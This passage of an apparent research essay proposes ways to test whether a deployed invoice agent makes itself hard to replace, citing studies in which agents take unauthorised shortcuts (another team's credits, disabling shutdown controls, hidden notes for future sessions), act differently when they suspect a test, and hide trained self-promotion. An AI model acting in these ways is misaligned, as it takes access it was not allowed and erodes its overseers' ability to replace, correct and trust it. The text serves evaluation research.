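*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that supports this test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were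 certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect.

For the invoice agent, it is better to keep the chance of replacement the same and change only what the decision depends on. Guaranteeing that the agent keeps its position however clear the folder is would also give it less reason to write a handover guide, since it would expect no successor. Even a conscientious agent might then leave a worse folder. The evaluator could prepare three versions of the firm's policy file, each saying that the office will review the agent in December and that it replaces about half of its agents. In the neutral version, the decision depends on licence prices, which the agent cannot affect. In the other two, it depends on a trial handover.

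| Rule in the policy file | Influence-seeking | Coding style | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps the agent if the trial handover is slow | Harder to take over | No change | Easier to take over |
| The firm keeps the agent if the trial handover is quick | Easier to take over | No change | Easier to take over |

The table shows what each explanation predicts compared with the neutral version. A conscientious agent that hears about a handover prepares for it under either rule. Only an agent whose behavior depends on its own position should leave a folder that is harder to use under one rule and clearer under the other.

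Let $K_{\text{slow}}(a)$ be agent $a$'s mean takeover cost under the rule that rewards a slow handover, and $K_{\text{neutral}}(a)$ its cost under the neutral rule. The response is

$$\Delta(a) = K_{\text{slow}}(a) - K_{\text{neutral}}(a)$$

In an invented example, the deployed agent leaves a takeover cost of 80 actions under a rule that rewards obscurity and 69 under one that doesn't. The memoryless baseline leaves 62 and 61. The deployed agent's response to the rule change is therefore 11 actions and the baseline's is 1, so the excess falls from 18 to 8. A difference in style adds the same number of actions under both rules, so it doesn't affect the response. The remaining 8 actions could come from style, or from influence-seeking that doesn't depend on the December review.

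A response of zero is weaker evidence than a positive one. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who wants to help people, look generous and save tax, but who wouldn't donate for any one of these benefits alone. Similarly, an agent might write an opaque script both because it is quick to write and because it protects the agent's position. If the quickness is reason enough, the agent will still write an opaque script when its position no longer depends on it.

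### What the agent knows about the change

The rule can affect the agent during the year only if the agent knows about it. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a man who plans to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an agent that never opened the policy file would not respond to the rule, however strongly it preferred to stay. The evaluator should therefore check that every agent read the rule, including the memoryless one, which must read it again in each session. She can also copy the agent partway through the year and ask the copy what the December decision depends on, so that the question does not influence the main run.

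Describing the rule may change more than the agent's beliefs about replacement. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read mechanically, their definition of intention implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. A policy file that mentions replacement could likewise lead a model to draw on stories about AI systems resisting shutdown. All three versions should therefore mention replacement in similar words.

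An agent may also suspect that it is being tested. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways. A rule that rewards slow handovers would look odd in the agent's instructions, but more ordinary in an email about budgets saying that the firm will keep its present agent if the trial handover overruns.

*HarvestBench* (2026) checked directly whether agents behave differently when they know they are being tested. In its game, agents deliver crops and can run over animals on the way. The researchers repeated the game with 30 random seeds under each of two new briefings, one saying that the agent was under evaluation and the other that the treatment of animals counted towards the score. Neither briefing made a statistically significant difference for Claude Haiku. Many models called the task a game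 or simulation in their reasoning, but this did not predict whether they spared the animals.

The invoice evaluator could add a similar briefing. If the agent's folder became clearer, that would show only that the agent can produce a clearer one. If nothing changed, evaluation may not affect the agent, or the agent may have suspected an evaluation from the start. An influence-seeking agent that suspected a test could write clearly under every rule, and it would then show no response to a change of rule.

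### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that do not

No published study appears to have varied the benefit of being hard to replace and then measured takeover cost. The closest template for such an experiment is *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task has an official route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. The researchers call taking the shortcut instrumental behaviour because such actions can be useful for many goals. Each task had eight variants, and each model ran every variant three times, giving 1,680 samples. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%).

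The table gives the number of samples with a shortcut in each variant. The paper reports the first and last counts, and the others follow from its total and the differences it gives between variants.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 samples |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Same, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
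| Same, but success is critical and the framing existential | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

Two variants permit the shortcut equally, but agents took it 7.6 percentage points more often in the one where it was useful. If they had taken shortcuts only out of habit, its usefulness should have made little difference. Telling them that success was critical did not raise the rate.

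However, the shortcuts helped the agents finish their assigned tasks. In one budget task, the official measures left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team without the finance department's approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the 86 cases with help from three language models. In 78 of them, the agent's text connected the shortcut to its assignment, and in 74 the agent had tried the official route first. These agents may have wanted only to finish the work. To test whether the invoice agent seeks influence, an evaluator would need to vary how much a messy folder helps the agent keep its job, while holding constant how much the folder helps it reconcile invoices.

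The sample is also uneven. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The count of 37 for the blocked route partly reflects whether an agent could get round the blockage.

The memory_keeper task closely resembles the invoice agent's situation. The agent resolves support tickets and passes on what the next shift needs through an approved queue. The shortcut in this task is to leave hidden local notes for future sessions. Three other tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so at most 13 of the 240 memory_keeper samples included a shortcut. In one case where the official route was blocked, Kimi K2.6 stopped the support-desk program so that the approved tool would process the handoff locally.

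*Instrumental Choices* does not measure switching cost, because no successor took over the workspaces. The tasks were also short, and the agents had no long-running memory. An evaluator could extend memory_keeper by adding the three December rules and giving each finished workspace to a successor, with and without the hidden notes.

The researchers also searched the agents' replies and readable reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. They found 11 clear cases. In ten, the agent did not take the shortcut. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible red-teaming exercise (a test by people looking for bad behaviour) but took the shortcut anyway. The search could not detect suspicions that an agent never wrote down, or any in the reasoning that was encrypted.

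### Seeking influence and having been selected for it

A clear response to the December rules would support the claim that the agent seeks influence, but would not show that training selected this tendency. The firm might have told the agent to "make yourself indispensable to the accounts office". The agent could also have developed the tendency from its own notes, since Shao and colleagues found that such notes can change an agent's behaviour without retraining.

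Training can also select a behaviour without producing an agent that seeks what training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which reaching a coin earns the reward. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent trained with coins in varied places went for the coin. Both agents were trained with the same reward, so we can't infer what an agent seeks from the reward alone.

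To show that training selected the tendency, a developer has to change the training. She could start several copies from the same checkpoint and vary the share of training episodes in which being hard to replace earns reward. If training selects the tendency, the takeover cost should depend on that share. Applying the December rules to each copy would show what training had selected. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, the takeover cost rises the same way under both explanations.

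| Episodes that reward being hard to replace | Takeover cost under the slow-handover rule | Response if training selected influence-seeking | Response if training selected a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 70 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 80 | 16 | 0 |

The developer would again need several copies at each level, and she shouldn't expect the effect to change linearly with the level. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a Llama model sought a relationship with its user by adding an adjustable amount of a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Users' attachment was highest at moderate settings and lower at the strongest one. An evaluator who tested only zero and an extreme setting could miss most of such an effect.

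This experiment would show that a pressure of this kind can produce influence-seeking. To show that the deployed agent's own training did so, the developer would have to identify a pressure in that training, such as a reward for contract renewals, and retrain the model with less of it. Comparing existing checkpoints takes less compute, but each training stage usually changes many things at once.

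### Trying the method on a known case

It would help to know whether the method detects an agent that does make itself hard to replace before anyone relies on the excess. Researchers have built models with related tendencies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting 56 models. The self-promotion models summarise information in ways that favour themselves, and the emotional-bond models steer conversations so that the user becomes attached. Further training taught the models not to admit this. The UK AI Security Institute published a similar self-promotion model, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses to test lie detectors. This model presents its comparisons of AI assistants as neutral and denies any bias.

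Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each of their models to find a hidden behaviour. With ordinary prompting, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs overall, but it reliably found self-promotion and emotional bonding, because both appear in normal replies. Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over the investigator's various tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Before trusting a takeover test, an evaluator should therefore check that it detects models built in several ways.

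In their main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of their adjusted model every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking settings raised users' reliance by 2.71 points on a 100-point scale and their distress at ending conversations by 6.04 points, compared with the relationship-avoiding settings. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, so an evaluator could use the model as a known case of reliance built without added usefulness. But these settings adjust the finished model and do not represent training pressure.

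None of these models is known to leave work that is hard to take over. A model that praises itself in conversation might keep an ordinary invoice folder, so finding no excess would not mean that the method had failed. The evaluator would need a model trained to leave such work, and Højmark and colleagues describe a training procedure she could adapt. To check their own method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They first instructed the model to act for that authority in a workspace full of conflicting preferences, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like its own aim, and trained the copy on the result.

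The evaluator could swap the authority for the aim of being hard to replace. She would also want a second model that always writes tangled scripts, whether or not it gains from them. Both should show an excess over the original model, but only the first should respond to the December rules. If the second also responds, the test is picking up something other than influence-seeking. Even if both models behave as expected, the method might miss influence-seeking that emerged during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours instilled through narrow extra training may be easier to find than those that emerge this way.

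### Whether the cause matters

The invoice firm might reply that it doesn't care about motives. It cannot replace its agent, the supplier can raise the price, and the clerk can't read the folder whether or not anyone meant it to be unreadable. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* takes a similar view of dependence in general, and recommends that organisations stay able to change their models, agent frameworks, interfaces and evaluation procedures. On this view, the total takeover cost matters more than the excess, because an agent whose takeover cost equals every baseline's can still be too hard for the firm to replace.

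This is right about the harm, but the firm also has to choose a remedy. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the program that monitors it. The developer would have to respond whether the agent was scheming or confused, but the right fix would be very different in each case.

*Instrumental Choices* reports that simple changes reduced how often agents took a shortcut. When the researchers repeated three of the tasks with the two Gemini models and the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles, stating the specific boundary in the prompt, and giving them an accepted way to record that they were blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. The reminder worked much better for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from seven shortcuts in nine runs to none, than for Gemini 3 Flash, which went from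 six to four.

If the invoice agent writes tangled scripts because it is under pressure to finish, giving it an accepted way to leave an invoice unresolved might help. If the clerks have lost the skill, they need practice, which a new agent would not give them. An influence-seeking agent could comply with a documentation rule and still leave out the one fact its successor needs. Withdrawing or retraining such an agent would make more sense, but would be an expensive way to fix bad coding style.

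The firm can take some precautions before it knows the cause, such as having another agent do the work for a week every quarter. This would expose missing knowledge, whatever the reason for it, and would give the present agent less time to become the only one that understands the folder.

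## When the workflow cannot be replayed

Having another agent do the invoices for a week every quarter would show the firm what its folder lacks, but not what that agent would have left after a whole year. To learn that, the evaluator would have to rerun the year with that agent, which may not be possible in a working firm. People have adapted to the original agent, and the firm has already made payments. The model may no longer be available, and the records omit things that people knew.

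### What a backup does not restore

Suppose the clerk moved to payroll in May, the office stopped checking small payments in July, and two suppliers redesigned their invoices because the agent kept querying the old ones. A baseline agent starting from the first day should receive the old invoices and work with a clerk who still reconciles by hand. The real clerk has since worked with the deployed agent for a year and can't reproduce how they worked before it. These changes are also part of the lock-in, though they might have happened with any agent.

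The evaluator can replace the bank with a simulated one, but the firm's history contains only the consequences of what the deployed agent did. If the agent paid one supplier early every month and the supplier then offered a discount for a two-year contract, nobody knows what the supplier would have offered an agent that paid on the last day. The evaluator cannot find out by paying on the last day now, because the firm has already signed the contract.

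Providers also retire their models. OpenAI lists 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same schedule. A firm that adopted the model on 13 November 2025, the date in its name, and used it for twelve months would have less than five months left for reruns. After that, neither the deployed agent nor its memoryless version could run again.

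Some of the agent's memory may be in a form that only the provider can read. When a conversation grows too long, software can compress the earlier part, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's documentation describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next run and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The firm can store this item and send it back, but cannot read it. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, or longer if they belong to a saved conversation. If the firm kept no logs of its own, most of the year's record could be missing.

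Deleting the provider's saved conversations does not make an agent memoryless if the firm's software keeps sending back the encrypted item. A successor from another developer can't use that item. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla AI, says that Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning, and that a plain-text handoff can only reconstruct it. Mozilla AI has an interest in this argument because it is building a product that leaves such state with the customer. The article also cites an OpenAI result that suggests how much hidden state can improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model's reasoning persist between turns and switched on compaction.

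Even complete logs leave out why people acted as they did. The manager might have kept the most difficult suppliers away from the agent in spring because it was new, then given them to it in September because the clerk was ill. The log would show a folder that became harder to take over in the autumn. An evaluator who did not know about the illness could wrongly blame this on a change in how the agent worked.

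### Substitutes for a rerun

Each substitute answers a slightly different question and needs its own assumptions.

| Substitute | What it can estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of agents to similar teams | The average excess across teams | Teams do not share files, staff or notes |
| Staggered introduction | The effect of having the agent for some months compared with not having it yet | Without the agent, early and late teams would have changed alike |
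| Simulated organisation | The excess inside the simulation | Simulated people adapt as real ones do |
| Simulator learned from logs | The excess for behaviour like that in the logs | The logs contain the reasons for what people did |
| Reweighted logs | The takeover cost a baseline agent would have left | The deployed agent sometimes made every choice the baseline agent would make |
| Outage or withdrawal | What users lose without the agent | Nothing else changed at the same time |

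Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions, but the firm has to plan it before any agent starts. The firm gives the deployed agent to a random half of its offices and a baseline agent to the rest. After a year, the same successor takes over every folder, and the difference between the two groups' average takeover costs estimates the average excess. This estimate includes the ways people's adaptation changed the folders, because people in both groups of offices worked with their agent all year. It does not show what would have happened in any one office with the other agent.

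Companies have run large trials of this kind to measure productivity. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. Even with that many developers, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

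A trial of lock-in would probably have fewer units, because each office produces only one folder. In an invented example, the number of actions a takeover requires has a standard deviation of 40 between offices, and the true excess is 18 actions. The firm would need about 78 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the 5% significance level.

People may also refuse to work as the trial requires. METR (2026) had this problem when it studied developers working with and without AI. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, reports that the study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30 to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where they depended on it most. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, and possibly higher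 pay, to improve compliance. But a shorter experiment could miss lock-in, which can take months to build up. The invoice firm could instead decide in advance which suppliers each office's agent must handle, and keep every office in its original group even if some staff go back to spreadsheets.

### Rotating agents within one team

A firm with only one office might alternate the two agents every quarter. Using the invented figures from the memoryless comparison, suppose the deployed agent adds 20 actions to a takeover each quarter, or 80 a year, and the baseline agent adds 15.5, or 62 a year.

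| Quarter | Agent in charge | Actions added | Takeover cost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deployed | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Baseline | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| 3 | Deployed | 20 | 55.5 |
| 4 | Baseline | 15.5 | 71 |

The average is 37.75 actions at the end of the deployed agent's quarters and 53.25 at the end of the baseline agent's. The baseline agent adds less every time, but it looks 15.5 actions worse because it always starts with what the deployed agent left.

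Comparing the increases instead of the totals would solve this only if the baseline agent added as much to an inherited folder as to its own. It may not, because, as in a fork, it may continue the deployed agent's scripts and habits. Medical researchers who give each patient two drugs in turn can leave a gap for the first drug to wear off, but a gap doesn't remove a script that four other scripts depend on. If many offices rotate agents in random order, the first quarter still gives a fair comparison because no agent has inherited anything yet, though it measures only one quarter's lock-in.

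### Introducing the agent office by office

A firm that cannot give every office an agent at once can randomize the order and compare the offices that have the agent with those still waiting. If the waiting offices use clerks, the comparison shows the agent's effect relative to clerks. To estimate the excess, the firm would have to give the waiting offices the baseline agent. Each office would then need a fresh folder when it switches to the deployed agent, because the baseline agent would have shaped the old one.

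Offices that already have the agent make poor controls. Suppose takeover cost rises by 5 actions a month wherever the agent works and stays flat elsewhere. One office gets the agent at the start of January and another at the start of July. From the end of June to the end of December, takeover cost rises by 30 actions in both. An evaluator who used the January office as the control would subtract 30 from 30 and conclude that the agent had not raised takeover cost.

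*Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) avoids this error by comparing developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with developers who had not yet adopted it. It follows 5,838 developers over 28 months and estimates that adoption added 41 commits (saved sets of code changes) a month and 0.83 programming languages per developer. However, the developers chose when to start, and Quispe dated adoption by the first commit that named Claude as co-author. Someone beginning an ambitious project might adopt the tool and write more code because of the project. The invoice firm would have a similar problem if it gave the agent first to the office with the most chaotic suppliers.

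Staggered introduction also leaves fewer offices as controls over time, and none once every office has the agent. The evaluator therefore learns least about the later months, when lock-in may be greatest.

### Simulated firms

An evaluator can simulate the firm and rerun the same year as often as she likes, with any agent that still runs. The simulation has to include people who learn, forget, change jobs and stop checking the agent's work, and its results depend on how she models them. The users simulated by Carroll and colleagues changed their tastes because the researchers had designed them to, and a simulated clerk will forget how to reconcile invoices only if someone programs the clerk to forget.

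She can vary the settings she is unsure of and report how much the excess changes. If it were 6 actions when the simulated clerks check every payment and 21 when they stop after a month, she should report both figures and then try to find out what the real clerks did.

A simulator can also be a model trained on the firm's logs to predict how suppliers and clerks respond to the agent's actions. This keeps realistic details that a designer would leave out, but its predictions can be wrong where the logs show correlation without causation. For example, the deployed agent may have written long explanations only about suppliers that the clerk already knew well and asked few questions about. The simulator might then predict that long explanations stop clerks from asking questions, so a baseline agent that explained everything would wrongly appear to have excluded the clerk from the work.

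The simulator's mistakes also accumulate. If each simulated reply had a 1% chance of sending the year in a direction it would not really have taken, only about 13% of simulated runs would get through 200 replies without such a mistake. The simulator is also least reliable in situations the logs don't cover, and a baseline agent may reach those quickly. In *The Replay Gap*, most early changes of model altered the next command.

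### Reweighting the logs

Logs can sometimes show what a baseline agent would have left without any simulator. If the deployed agent sometimes behaved as the baseline agent would, the evaluator can give those runs more weight and the others less. Let $\pi_d(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the deployed agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ the same probability for the baseline agent. A run of $H$ steps gets the weight

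$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_d(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

With $n$ logged runs, each ending in a takeover cost $K_i$, the estimate for the baseline agent is

$$\hat K(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i K_i$$

The probabilities of the suppliers' and clerks' responses cancel out of the weight, provided that people respond in the same way to the same action whichever agent takes it. The log must also contain everything that influenced both the agent's choices and the takeover cost. And the deployed agent must have had some chance of making every choice the baseline agent would make, because reweighting the log cannot account for actions that never occur in it.

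Suppose the deployed agent records a freight exception in a table one time in six and as free text otherwise, while the baseline agent uses a table one time in three. A step with a table gets a weight of $\frac{1/3}{1/6} = 2$, and a step with free text gets $\frac{2/3}{5/6} = 0.8$. The average weight is 1, so the estimate is right on average. The mean squared weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(2^2) + \tfrac{5}{6}(0.8^2) = 1.2$$

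This number determines how much information the logs lose. The effective number of runs is roughly the actual number divided by the mean squared weight, so 10,000 runs of one step are worth about 8,300. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weights multiply. After ten steps the product is 6.2, and 10,000 runs are worth about 1,600. After 50 steps it is

$$1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100$$

and 10,000 runs are worth about one. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few runs that happened to contain many tables.

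Processing a year of invoices takes far more than 50 steps, and the firm has only one log of it. Reweighting could still help with a short decision that recurs, such as how to file one kind of exception. The evaluator would need to know how likely each agent is to make each choice, which she can estimate by having the agent make the same decision many times, if the model can still be run.

### Staying because switching is costly, or because the agent fits

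A firm may keep renewing its agent because leaving is hard or because the agent suits its invoices, so renewals alone are not clear evidence of lock-in. Economists have the same difficulty explaining why customers keep buying one brand.

Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) separates two reasons why people who have done something before are more likely to do it again. Doing it may have changed them or their circumstances, which is called state dependence, or they may have differed from other people all along. Heckman illustrates both with urns. In one version, as in David's, every draw changes what is in the urn. In another, each person's urn has different contents from the start, and drawing doesn't change them. Both versions can produce long runs of one colour.

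Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, applied the distinction to households buying margarine and refrigerated orange juice. A simple version of their model, adapted to firms choosing agents and leaving out random variation, gives the value of agent $j$ to firm $i$ in month $t$ as

$$u_{ijt} = \alpha_{ij} - \eta\, p_{jt} + \gamma\, s_{ijt}$$

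Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is how well the agent fits the firm, $p_{jt}$ is its price, and $s_{ijt}$ is 1 if the firm used the same agent last month and 0 otherwise. The inertia is $\gamma$, and dividing it by $\eta$ converts it to money. If $\gamma$ is zero, the firm stays only because of fit and price.

Temporary discounts help to distinguish inertia from stable preferences. Suppose an agent's price halves for one month and 20 firms switch to it. If all 20 leave when the price goes back up, there is little sign of inertia. If 12 stay, their original preferences can't explain it, because they had passed over the agent at that price before. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi let households' tastes vary very flexibly in their model and still found inertia. They also considered whether the inertia came from the effort of searching for other brands or from learning about the product, but a form of loyalty fitted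 the purchases better.

Learning is harder to rule out as a reason for staying with an agent than with a brand of margarine. Most people already know what margarine tastes like, but a firm may discover only after a month that an agent handles its freight charges well. Some of the 12 firms may have stayed for that reason.

Even a good estimate of $\gamma$ covers the whole cost of switching, including the suppliers' quirks and the paperwork, so the evaluator would need to compare it with an estimate of $\gamma$ for customers of a baseline agent.

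### Outages, bans and withdrawals

An interruption outside the firm's control takes the agent away from people who would have kept it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, and OpenAI restored access late that month. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared open-source developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, a total of 88,022 people, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They argue that a sudden loss is easier to interpret than gradual adoption, because it affects all users at once and they don't choose when it happens. Losing ChatGPT reduced the developers' output of code by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

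Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban over a shorter period. They compared the four working days before it with the four after it for more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days after the ban. Experienced users' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as resolving issues. Bonabi and colleagues, in contrast, found that access benefited novices' productivity most. The results may differ because of their longer window, different measures or different comparison countries.

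During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, developers there could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, and could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. The ban's effects therefore reflect the loss of one chatbot when substitutes were available. The ban also happened before agents could run a workflow for months.

Shorter outages have also had measurable effects. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to study investors. SMU, Cheng's university, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Researchers can also arrange a withdrawal, as in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, whose participants went without language models for four days and then gave interviews. The study revealed gaps in how they worked but did not measure the size of the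 effect against a control group.

A larger withdrawal seemed likely in autumn 2026. SpaceX had acquired Cursor, a code editor that offers several companies' models. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models to the editor on 12 November because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Developers would have kept the same editor but lost one company's models, which is closer to replacing an agent than to losing AI altogether.

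The withdrawal never took place. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended access at the deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, now called Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) also describes the extension as temporary and the agreement as a reversal.

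Even if OpenAI had gone ahead, the effect would have been hard to measure. Developers had 76 days' notice, so some would have moved before the deadline. Others could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly. Anyone who moved in September chose to, and may have been someone who finds moving easy.

### Why an outage does not measure the excess

An outage shows how much work the firm loses without its agent, whereas the excess is the difference between that loss and the loss it would have had with a baseline agent. Suppose the invoice firm reconciles 100 invoices a day with its agent and 40 when the agent is offline, a loss of 60. If a baseline agent had done the same job for a year, the firm might also have reconciled 100 a day, and 45 during an outage, a loss of 55. The excess would then be only 5 invoices a day, but the firm can't calculate it from the outage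 because it observes only the loss of 60.

Much of that loss is unrelated to how hard the agent is to replace. Even an agent that leaves a clear folder does no work while its provider's servers are down. In a short outage, the firm will probably wait for the agent to return, so no successor opens the folder. To estimate the excess more closely, an evaluator would need outages that last long enough for someone else to take over the work, at comparable firms that use the baseline agent.

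### Reporting a range, or no estimate

When no substitute gives a single credible figure, the evaluator may still be able to bound the excess. Suppose a successor needs 80 actions to take over the firm's only folder. The evaluator writes a guide to every supplier quirk she can find and tidies the ledger, and the same successor then needs 45. It needs 90 for the hardest folder from any comparable office. If a baseline agent's folder would have taken between 45 and 90 actions, the excess is between −10 and 35 actions.

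All these numbers are invented, but a real range could easily include zero too. The evaluator then couldn't tell whether the deployed agent made itself harder to replace than the baseline agent would have been. As with the bounds on the number of affected workflows, narrowing the range takes more data or stronger assumptions, and the evaluator should state which assumption sets each end. A confidence interval around one preferred figure would hide how much the result depends on the assumptions.

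Sometimes she cannot justify any limits on the excess. The provider may have retired the model, the firm may have no comparable office, and the deployed agent may never have made the choices a baseline agent would have made. Any range would then depend on her guess about the missing folder, so she should report no estimate of the excess. She can still report the count of 80 actions, which the firm needs before it renews the contract.
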